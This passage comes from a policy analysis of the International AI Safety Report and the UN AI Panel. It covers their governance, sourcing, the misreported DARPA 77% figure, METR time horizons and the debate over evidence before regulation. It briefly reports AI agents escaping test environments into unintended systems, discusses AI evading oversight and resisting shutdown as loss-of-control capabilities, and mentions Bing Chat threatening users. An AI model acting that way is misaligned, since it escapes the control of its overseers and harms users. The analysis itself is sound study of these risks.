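This problem persists even without government approval. No government approved the UN Panel's report, yet Ressa told the General Assembly that consensus had pulled the members towards the centre, and that the text was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". By her account, the report understates the members' concern, so it is not their best estimate of the danger. The Chinese commentary from Fudan University described the same consensus as the Panel's main achievement, since experts from different countries and disciplines had agreed on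 several core issues within months. Both views can be right, because agreement among members as differently placed as the Panel's Americans, Chinese, Iranians and Russians is good evidence for the points they agree on, but not evidence about the points they dropped.

The Report partly solves this problem by letting the Chair settle the wording, so the writers can describe a disagreement without first getting everyone to agree on how to describe it. But the Report then depends heavily on the judgement of one person, who also campaigns publicly on AI risk.

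The benefit of government approval is less clear for AI governance. The IPCC's summaries feed into negotiations under a climate treaty, where prior agreement on the science saves a lot of argument. The nearest equivalent for the UN Panel is the Global Dialogue, a forum for discussion that doesn't produce binding commitments. If a government approved an AI assessment line by line, others would have few negotiations in which to hold it to that text. Approval by consensus would also let any government block the text, and at least one large AI power opposed the Panel from the start. For now, the drawbacks of approval would probably outweigh the benefits. If governments began to negotiate a treaty on AI, the case for approving at least a short summary would become much stronger.

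### Proposals for other designs

Some alternatives would have given governments more power than they have now. An early draft of the UN resolution, from March 2025, divided the Panel into an expert committee of 20 and an advisory committee of 40. The Secretary-General would have appointed the experts and, according to the clause quoted in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC (2025)), their two chairs. States later replaced the two committees with a single body that elects its own leaders.

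Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted to go further and give the 40 advisory seats to states. They wrote their proposal at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative in response to the draft. It would work as follows:

- The General Assembly elects 40 states to a council for three years, and the council approves a slate of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government.
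- Four working groups report twice a year, and the experts combine their findings into an annual report that includes all credible positions.
- The experts' text stands unless two-thirds of the council votes to change it. Any state on the council can add a footnote of dissent.
- The council approves the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds.

This would prevent the deadlock that a consensus rule allows. If all 40 states voted, 27 could approve a report over the objections of the other 13, which could only record their dissent in footnotes. The working groups could also publish preliminary drafts without waiting for the council, so urgent findings would not be delayed.

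However, the same 27 states could rewrite a scientific finding against the experts' wishes. Morse and colleagues openly describe this as a way to "overrule" the expert committee, and they do not include the veto that protects the IPCC's authors. A majority might want to strengthen a warning because its members buy AI, or weaken one because they hope to attract investment. Readers would no longer know whether a sentence was there because of the evidence. Giving the experts a veto over amendments, while keeping the footnotes and the two-thirds rule for approval, would avoid most of this.

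Bommasani proposes a process that doesn't involve governments. Bommasani, who has been one of the Report's writers, thinks that the Report should continue to summarise evidence, but that no institution helps AI researchers form a consensus. Under the proposal, this would be the job of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that over 16,000 people attended in 2024. NeurIPS could begin with a standing working group, a special track for papers on AI policy, and debates with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after.

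Bommasani has fairly narrow questions in mind. For example, the EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with methods that reflect the "state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which methods those are. They also disagree about whether laws should single out models by the amount of computing power used to train them. An agreed answer to either question would help regulators, but neither the Report nor the UN Panel was set up to produce one.

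Bommasani expects the objection that AI researchers are too divided, and replies that climate scientists also disagreed strongly before the IPCC's long effort brought them together. Researchers who can't agree on the size of a risk may still agree on how to measure it. Industry influence is a harder problem, since NeurIPS relies heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani believes the conference could manage this influence in much the same way it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand a paper to someone else, while a recommendation on which models to regulate could affect most of the large sponsors at once.

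Bommasani also warns that parallel attempts to form a consensus may fragment it. The proposal predates the UN Panel, and the warning has become more relevant since then.

Tucker and colleagues suggest smaller changes that the UN Panel could make without a new resolution. It could publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it treats minority positions and release summaries of its meetings. If it also let members sign short statements of disagreement, as the Report lets its advisers do, readers could see some of what lies above Ressa's "floor". These changes would take little time and need no government's permission, so they seem a better first step than any redesign.

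### The secretariats and the search for a permanent home

The Report still depends on the British government, its first host. In 2024 its Secretariat was based in the government's AI Safety Institute, with one colleague at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. By 2026, the renamed AI Security Institute supplied nine of the Secretariat's staff and Mila supplied five. The Crown also owns the text. Bengio has thanked the government for its operational support and for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

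The Secretariat also has editorial duties, however. Under the 2024 rules, it collects the advisers' comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. The institute also commented on the interim edition. None of this shows that British officials have influenced the findings, but a sceptical government elsewhere could reasonably ask how anyone would know if they had.

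The 2024 rules required the Secretariat to explore ways of producing reports beyond that year, and to aim to announce a plan before the first full edition came out. The series continued, and in February 2026 it was still based at the same British institute. If a future British government lost interest, the Report would need a new host quickly. Moving it into the UN would give it a broader base, but would also put it under a mandate that 193 states can rewrite.

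The UN Panel has a formal place in an international organisation but less secure funding. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions, which must be public. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues complained that the Panel had not published the amounts or any conditions, and recommended a common pool so that nobody could link a donor's money to a particular piece of work. The Fudan commentary was less concerned about rich countries paying, but wanted them to share skills and control of the institution as well. Money is evidently tight, since Bengio used the June briefing to ask governments to pay for more in-person meetings.

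The UN's digital office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies assisted with the *Preliminary Report*. Three editors from the United Nations University also helped draft it, and answer to the Panel, not the UN, on content. Tucker and colleagues would prefer a clearer separation, because the digital office has its own policy aims.

Its head, Amandeep Gill, was also the UN's nominee among the Report's advisers as of July 2025. At least four Panel members besides Bengio have worked on the Report as writers or advisers. These connections help the two bodies avoid duplicating work, but they make each a weaker check on the other.

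Governments could change or end the Panel's mandate before the first members' appointments end in February 2029. In 2027 the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which it first decided to create the Panel, and it may use that review to decide whether the Panel's terms of reference continue.

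## How evidence is weighed and kept current

The experts who write the Report control its wording but must rely on evidence that others produced. Much of it comes from the companies whose products they are assessing, and some goes out of date before the Report appears.

### What counts as evidence

Because the field is "developing at pace", the UK government's 2024 rules let the writers use sources that have not been peer reviewed, meaning checked by independent specialists as journals require. The writers must still cite only "high-quality sources", but the rules do not define high quality, so they must judge it themselves.

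This exception would be hard to drop because journals often take many months to review a paper. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025. If it had relied on journals alone, it would mostly have described models that developers had already replaced.

Bengio and colleagues cited articles from journals such as *Science* alongside many preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for review. They also used companies' reports on their own models, tests by independent groups and government institutes, incident records, and forecasts. Each kind of source has its own weakness. A preprint may contain a mistake that a reviewer would have noticed. Test results depend on the testers' prompts and tools, and outsiders have reportedly found stronger hacking skills in some models than pre-release tests had. Incident records leave out whatever went unnoticed or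 unpublished. Nobody can check a forecast until its date has passed.

Studies can also find opposite effects. Bengio and colleagues cited some in which programmers finished certain tasks 20–30% faster with AI assistants, and another in which AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks. The programmers in that study believed that AI had made them more productive, so a government that relied on their own reports would have been misled.

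### What the asterisks mean

An asterisk in the Report's reference list marks a source as "industry-affiliated", meaning that a for-profit AI company published it or that more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. Two of the three references behind the 20–30% figure have an asterisk, while the study that found a slowdown has none. Industry affiliation doesn't make the 20–30% figure wrong, but a careful reader would want to know about it.

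The asterisks are especially useful in the section on cyberattacks, where a table on recent trends cites 14 sources, 11 of them with an asterisk. Some of those 11 come from security firms such as Zscaler and Dragos, which sell protection against the attacks they describe. The writers seem to have interpreted "AI company" broadly, which was sensible.

However, the definition leaves out some interests. A paper with four company employees among its ten authors gets no asterisk, and neither does a university paper that a company paid for. Team Atlanta's report on its own AI system, which won a cybersecurity competition, has none either. Papers with an asterisk can still be critical, and one argues that cybersecurity tests of AI models fail to capture real-world risk.

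The executive summary has no references at all, so officials who read only that part never see an asterisk.

### When developers hold the data

Labelling a claim as a company's own does not make it easier to check. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in a break-in. Outsiders could not see how the attacker had used the models, so Bengio and colleagues could only present the figure as one developer's account.

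Claims that something has not happened are harder still to assess. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a victim may not know whether a human directed the attack, and a developer that does know may not report it.

Missing data also leaves some estimates with very wide ranges. Developers keep learning to train equally good models with less computing power. Outside researchers estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year, but they cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, that range compounds to an improvement of between 16-fold and nearly 1,300-fold. Developers presumably know their own figures, and publishing them would narrow the range more than another outside study could.

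### Words for uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues mostly express uncertainty in ordinary language. In the table on cyberattacks, for example, they judge that AI has "very likely" contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and that its contribution to data theft "appears to be limited". They give reasons for these judgements but don't attach probabilities to the words.

The IPCC's authors have two fixed scales for this purpose. The scale for confidence runs from very low to very high, and combines the quality of the evidence with the amount of agreement among experts. The scale for likelihood is as follows:

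| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Bengio and colleagues based their judgement about AI's role in the rise in phishing on two observations, that the task is clearly within AI's abilities and that several sources report attackers using it. An official used to climate reports might take the judgement to mean there is at least a 90% chance that AI contributed, but the argument, though reasonable, doesn't produce that figure. In the IPCC's terms, the judgement is closer to a statement of confidence.

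A confidence scale would probably suit the Report better than a likelihood scale. The finding that criminals use AI would get high confidence, while most claims about loss of control would get low confidence because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. Readers could compare these ratings at a glance and see whether they had changed since the last edition. Probabilities would be much harder to defend, since researchers have no long record of similar events from which to calculate them.

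Such a scale would also have exposed a problem with one of the Report's most important sentences. The executive summary states without qualification that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. In the relevant section, however, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to pose this risk, and at what level. The conclusion may still have been right, but it needed more careful wording.

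### Forecasts and scenarios for 2030

The 2026 edition included forecasts and scenarios to show policymakers a range of possible futures. The forecasts are usefully specific. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts' median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They also gave AI models a 50% chance of solving 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030.

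Numerical estimates also show how much experts disagree, not just that they do. A pilot study asked whether AI might soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events of all kinds, gave it 8%.

They need careful editing, though. The chapter's key points say that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text says roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures are consistent with fivefold growth each year, which gives 125 after three years and 3,125 after five. The figures may have different starting points, but the chapter does not explain the difference.

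The OECD's scenarios describe four ways in which progress might go:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants that can operate a computer and correct some of their errors | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
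| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | Growth in the power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks, but mostly lag behind them in physical ones | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible, and Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts about which was most likely. Governments can use the scenarios to test whether a policy would work under very different conditions, but not to justify preparing more for one future than for another.

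### Where the 77% came from

According to the executive summary of the 2026 edition, in one competition "an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source programs without human help.

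Bengio and colleagues cite two sources for the statistic. One, DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), reports that the competitors' systems found 54 planted flaws in total. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Andrew Carney, presented this as 54 out of 70, or 77%, under the heading of aggregate results. The 77% is therefore the combined result for all seven systems.

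The other source is the winning team's own report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), which lists how many flaws each system found. The best system found 43 of the 70, or 61%, so no single system reached 77%.

DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raised the combined result to 86%. If all of the winner's 43 still count, its share becomes 68%. The DARPA page that the Report cites for the 77% now gives a different number.

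| Text | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's slides | Seven systems together found 77% of the planted flaws | Carney |
| Winning team's report | The best system found 61% | Kim and colleagues |
| The Report, main text | One AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had introduced, and some others | Bengio and colleagues |
| The Report, key points of the section | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software, which put it in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams | Bengio and colleagues |
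| The Report, executive summary | An AI agent found 77% of the flaws present in real software | Bengio and colleagues |
| DARPA's corrected page | The teams together found 86% of the planted flaws | DARPA |

The main text already contained the confusion between one system and seven. The executive summary then left out that the organisers had planted the flaws. They could calculate that an agent had found 77% of the flaws only because they knew how many they had planted. Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so the same percentage can't be calculated for one.

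The claim about 400 teams doesn't fit this competition. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 teams entered and that the seven finalists' systems ran without human intervention. The 400 figure probably belongs to a different contest.

Calling the systems "agents" also obscures how much they relied on older methods. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, fuzzing, in which a program feeds software large numbers of inputs until something goes wrong. Under ideal conditions, fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. The system with the second-highest count in the final relied mainly on such techniques and used language models only in support. But the competitors found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, a result that Zhang and colleagues credit largely to the language models. Their analysis came out a few days after the Report, so Bengio and colleagues could not have used it.

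Some of these problems may understate what AI can do. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, so their scores probably understate their abilities. The executive summary also leaves out the 18 genuine flaws the teams found in addition to the planted ones, although genuine flaws are better evidence of how the systems perform on real software.

An accurate sentence might have been: "In one competition, seven AI systems together found most of the flaws that organisers had planted in real software, and the best single system found about 60%." The conclusion that AI is good at finding vulnerabilities would still hold, but a minister would have had a more realistic idea of what an attacker could do with one system.

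### How fast the findings aged

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The half-hour figure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, and "reliably" means an 80% chance of success. At a 50% chance, the figure was just over two hours.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, runs an AI agent on each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

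In August 2025, METR published an estimate of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Newer models soon did much better. The later figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which compiles METR's results.

| Date METR added the model | Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2.3 hours | METR |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4.9 hours | Metavert |
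| 4 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | About 5.9 hours | Metavert |
| 20 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Metavert |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Metavert |

The two-hour figure was therefore out of date when the Report appeared, and the best measured horizon had grown about sevenfold by May. The 80% horizon has followed a similar trend. If it grew at the same rate, it rose from the half hour given in the 2026 edition to roughly three hours within a few months. Developers have released stronger models since May, so these figures are also out of date.

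The measurements are much less precise than the table suggests. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which quotes a METR researcher calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that errors in the human times may have inflated the 50% horizons of the best models. Correcting these errors might lower the horizons by around 30%, although METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Even a 60% reduction would leave Claude Mythos Preview above six hours, so the rise is too large to be a statistical accident.

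A bigger problem is that METR is running out of difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published five days before the Report, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents could do almost all of it. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. A new edition of the Report may therefore have no good current number to replace the old one.

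The forecasts built on these measurements have also become dated. Bengio and colleagues used a trend in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. A forum analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that it has doubled about every three and a half months since early 2024. Going from half an hour to an eight-hour working day takes four doublings, or 28 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one.

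The OECD's third scenario, in which progress simply continues, now looks cautious for programming. A month of work is about 160 hours, ten times the horizon that METR measured in May 2026. Agents would reach that level in spring 2028 on the slower trend and in spring 2027 on the faster one, but only at a 50% success rate and on self-contained tasks with clear instructions. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work, so they might still not become the expert collaborators the scenario describes until 2030.

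The statement about loss of control is harder to check because it combines several findings. Bengio and colleagues reasoned that an AI system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to shut it down, and that existing systems could do these things only in simple forms or in laboratories. The finding about long plans relied partly on METR's time horizons, and has weakened as those horizons have grown. Some of the evidence on whether AI could copy itself to other computers was already old when the edition was published. One chart shows tests of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, although the same edition lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among current models.

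Since then, agents have got out of test environments and into systems their developers had not meant them to reach. These incidents show that some of the behaviour the 2026 edition described as limited to laboratories has appeared outside them. They do not prove the 2026 statement wrong, because they fall short of what Bengio and colleagues meant by loss of control. A government that reads the statement today should treat it as a judgement about the models of 2025, and ask for a new one.

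### Faster updates and shorter reviews

Bengio and colleagues introduced the Key Updates to deal with this problem. The first came out on 15 October 2025, almost nine months after the full edition (Australian Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025), and the second followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, *Second key update*, 2025).

The Key Updates were faster mainly because each covered only part of the Report's subject. They still drew on outside advice. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) lists an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, and the Australian pages name four civil society and industry contributors from Australia alone.

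The first update had already reported the time horizon of just over two hours. The full edition repeated that figure four months later, although METR had published one about twice as high in December. A government that waited for the full edition would have learnt nothing new on this point.

In 2026, the UN Panel's thematic briefs offered another way to respond quickly to events. METR's web page is even faster, because an evaluation typically takes one or two weeks. But the page covers only one kind of measurement, and METR does not test every major model. Someone still has to compare the results with other evidence and explain what they mean for a government.

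This comparison suffers most when time is short. The AI Cyber Challenge shows how evidence can improve over a few months. When DARPA announced the results in August 2025, it gave the wrong number of planted flaws. The winning team's detailed scores came out in September, and an analysis comparing the systems with ordinary fuzzing followed in February. An update written in August would have had to rely on the announcement alone. Shorter reviews also leave less time for specialists in other fields to object, which matters more for a disputed judgement about loss of control than for a test score.

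Yet a long review doesn't guarantee accuracy. The 77% figure got through a process that involved over 100 experts, even though one of the two cited sources contained the correct result for a single system. One person could have caught the error in a few minutes by opening that source. Checking every number in the executive summary this way would be quick enough to include in even the shortest update.

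Corrections after publication could be just as simple. In March 2026, METR found a mistake that had affected its measurements, corrected them and recorded the change on its page with the date. The Report's Secretariat could keep a similar public list for the main figures in each edition, showing which the writers have corrected and which newer evidence has made out of date.

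## Deciding before the evidence is conclusive

Even if every figure in an assessment were correct and current, governments would have to make decisions while many questions about the risks of AI remained open. In the 2025 edition of the Report, Bengio explained this evidence dilemma: early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the harm.

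The dilemma arises because some risks grow faster than researchers can study them. Bengio gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A two-year study that began while the problem was still negligible would have produced results a year too late. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting, and the more valuable it is to prepare.

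The wording changed in 2026 in a way that makes early action look riskier. Bengio and colleagues warned that governments that act too early might entrench ineffective measures or introduce harmful ones. A useless rule does little damage if a government can drop it the following year, but it may last for decades once companies and regulators have organised their work around it. Some existing rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. These thresholds don't count the computing power a model uses when it answers questions, which developers can now also increase to improve the model.

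The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI focuses mainly on the danger of waiting. It wrote that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but that by the time they have it, "it might be too late to make them". It acknowledged that anyone who decides now lacks sufficient scientific grounding, but its statements of the dilemma don't mention the possible consequences of a bad early decision. The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" because better tests, methods for examining the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release could all produce evidence sooner.

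António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was blunter when the report came out. He told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026) and said that "the cost of waiting is rising" (United Nations, 2026). This is a political judgement that goes further than the Panel's findings. Whether a government should wait depends on how likely the risk is, what the proposed measure would cost, and whether good evidence is likely to arrive in time.

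### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. The numbers are invented for illustration and don't describe any actual AI risk.

Suppose a serious risk has a 10% probability of being real. If it is real and nobody does anything, it will cost society 1,000. A government can adopt a measure that costs 30 and averts 80% of the loss. It can act now, never act, or wait and act only if evidence shows that the risk is real.

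If the government acts now, it pays 30 whether or not the risk is real. If the risk is real, society still loses 200, the remaining 20% of the loss. The expected cost, the average over all outcomes weighted by probability, is 30 + 0.1 × 200 = 50. Never acting has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.

The cost of waiting depends on whether the evidence arrives before the harm. Let *q* be the probability that the harm comes first if the risk is real. Assume to begin with that the evidence is perfect, so that it always reveals a real risk and never raises a false alarm. There are then three possible outcomes:

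- The risk is not real, and the government pays nothing.
- The risk is real and the harm comes first, which costs 1,000.
- The risk is real and the evidence comes first. The government pays 30 for the measure and society loses 200, for a total of 230.

The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.1 × [1,000*q* + 230(1 − *q*)], or 23 + 77*q*. This is less than 50 when *q* is below 27/77, or about 35%. Waiting can be the better choice even with a one-in-three chance that the evidence will come too late, because in 90% of cases the risk isn't real and the government never has to pay for the measure.

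Evidence about AI is far from perfect, though. If it detects a real risk only 70% of the time, the average cost of a real risk is 0.7 × 230 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 461, even when the evidence arrives before the harm. The expected cost of waiting becomes 0.1 × [1,000*q* + 461(1 − *q*)], or 46.1 + 53.9*q*, so waiting is better only when *q* is below 3.9/53.9, or about 7%.

| Choice | Expected cost | When it beats acting now |
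|---|---|---|
| Act now | 50 | – |
| Never act | 100 | Never |
| Wait for perfect evidence | 23 + 77*q* | *q* below about 35% |
| Wait for evidence that detects 70% of real risks | 46.1 + 53.9*q* | *q* below about 7% |

A government that is fairly sure it has time should therefore still hesitate to wait if its tests miss three real dangers in ten. False alarms strengthen the case for acting now. If the tests also wrongly indicated danger in 10% of the cases where the risk wasn't real, the loss from waiting would rise by 2.7, and the threshold would fall from 7% to about 2%.

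The result also depends on the probability that the risk is real. With perfect evidence, the threshold for *q* is 74% if that probability is 5%, but only 16% if it is 20%. Two officials who disagree only about this probability could therefore read the same assessment and reasonably reach opposite conclusions about waiting.

The example leaves out that governments can reverse some measures and that bad rules can do harm, both of which matter a lot in practice. If the government could recover half the measure's cost whenever the risk turned out not to be real, acting now would cost only 36.5, and waiting for the 70% evidence would never be cheaper. If the measure instead did 30 of damage on top of its cost, for instance by delaying a useful medical product, acting now would cost 80, and waiting for perfect evidence would be better whenever *q* was below 73%. A rule that expires unless lawmakers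 renew it is therefore much easier to justify on weak evidence than one that is hard to repeal.

The calculation also treats a guaranteed loss of 50 as equivalent to a 5% chance of losing 1,000. Many people would pay extra to avoid the larger loss. Bengio leaves policymakers to decide how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous.

### What an assessment can supply

A government that tried this calculation for a real risk could get only some of the numbers from an assessment.

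| Number in the example | What an assessment can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the risk is real (10%) | The range of expert opinion and the reasons for it | A figure based on a long record of similar cases |
| Size of the loss (1,000) | Descriptions of possible harms and data on past ones | An agreed way to compare deaths, lost income and lost freedom |
| Cost of the measure (30) | Evidence on some benefits that a rule might delay | The cost of a particular rule in a particular country |
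| Share of the loss averted (80%) | Results from tests of safeguards | Good evidence of how well most measures work in practice |
| Chance that the harm comes first (*q*) | Trends in capabilities and examples of risks that emerged quickly | The timing of a sudden advance |
| Chance that evidence detects a real risk (70%) | Known weaknesses of the tests | The share of all dangers that the tests miss |

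Perhaps the most serious gap in the evidence is how well safety measures work, because this matters for every risk. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well developers' risk management practices work in the real world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted over 40 types of governance instruments, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that they rarely include measurement of their own real-world effectiveness. Governments therefore often know more about a risk than about how well the measures against it work.

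The Report omits the drawbacks of acting, partly by design. Bengio did not discuss how different approaches to regulation might affect how fast companies develop AI and people adopt it. A government would need its own economists to assess those effects.

Rough estimates can rule out some choices. In the example, acting now is better than never acting if the probability that the risk is real exceeds 3.75%. Officials who can't tell whether the probability is 5% or 20% still know that they shouldn't ignore the risk indefinitely. They would need better evidence only to choose between acting now and waiting.

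### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Most people in this debate accept that policy should be based on evidence, but they disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it restricts a technology. In 2024, Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" to justify policies that commit a government heavily. They also wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. For example, if a chatbot only repeats instructions that a search engine would find just as quickly, restricting the chatbot does little for safety.

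Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases remain. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before exploding during its tenth.

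Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. They present three similar-sounding statements with the subjects blanked out and ask readers to guess where each came from. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of the US Congress opposing a Californian AI bill. They add that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it did not disclose.

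These comparisons prove less than they seem to. The tobacco industry's appeal to uncertainty was misleading because good evidence already showed that smoking harmed people, but the same words could fairly describe an AI risk that nobody has yet observed. Industry ties are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

More usefully, the paper distinguishes *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which can produce the missing evidence.

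The two sides have moved closer on this point. Leading supporters of evidence-based policy now want governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and legally protect outside researchers. They also acknowledge that industries have misused demands for evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to restrict what developers can build or release.

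Other critics worry more about the harm that rules based on speculation could do. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. In the 2024 letter, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that the Californian bill put too much emphasis on hypothetical risks and could have unintended consequences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton University, make the more basic objection that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from future, highly general AI are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. They argue that governments shouldn't act on such estimates.

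This objection deserves attention. In the worked example, raising the possible loss from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would make acting now better than never acting, even if the chance that the risk was real were only about 1 in 27,000. No expert can reliably tell such a probability from zero. By this reasoning, anyone who described a large enough disaster could justify almost any rule.

A government that never acts on a possible loss of 1,000 behaves as though the probability of that loss were below 3.75%, even if it refuses to estimate it. When nobody can estimate a risk well, starting with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse seems better than doing nothing or imposing a broad ban.

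People sometimes also ask for more evidence of harms that are already well documented. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, dismissed concerns about discrimination by AI, saying there hadn't been "massive evidence" of it. Yet Bengio included biased outputs among the harms already well established in January 2025.

Members of the Report's team disagree about this. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were among the writers of the 2026 edition, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. People can agree on what the evidence is and still disagree about how much of it a government needs before it acts.

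### Measures that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would help governments learn about AI risks, such as registering the most advanced models and protecting whistleblowers. The worked example gives a rough idea of what such policies might be worth. Suppose *q* is 20%. If the evidence detects 70% of real risks, waiting costs about 57, so the government should act now at a cost of 50. With perfect evidence, waiting would cost only about 38. A policy that made the evidence perfect would therefore be worth up to about 12, more than a third of the cost of the measure. No real policy could do that, but a partial improvement could still be valuable.

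**Disclosure** gives outsiders some of what developers know, including what data they trained a model on and what went wrong in internal tests. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data, so a regulator who knew what the data contained would have a better idea of what the model could do. But companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping their models secure.

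The main weakness of disclosure is that the company writes the documents itself. Voluntary promises have produced very uneven results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House. OpenAI earned 83% of the available points and Apple earned 13%. No one had set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

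Mandatory disclosure can also backfire, because a company that may have to hand over its records has a reason to keep fewer of them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later count against them in court. They propose requiring developers to document risks and letting courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. This would make it riskier to leave a known problem out of the records, although a developer could still describe it in vague terms.

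**Incident reporting** collects cases in which AI has caused harm. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain public databases, and a few jurisdictions now require some developers to report serious incidents. Such reports work best for common, limited harms. For example, if banks report early cases of a new type of voice-cloning fraud, they may be able to prevent many later ones.

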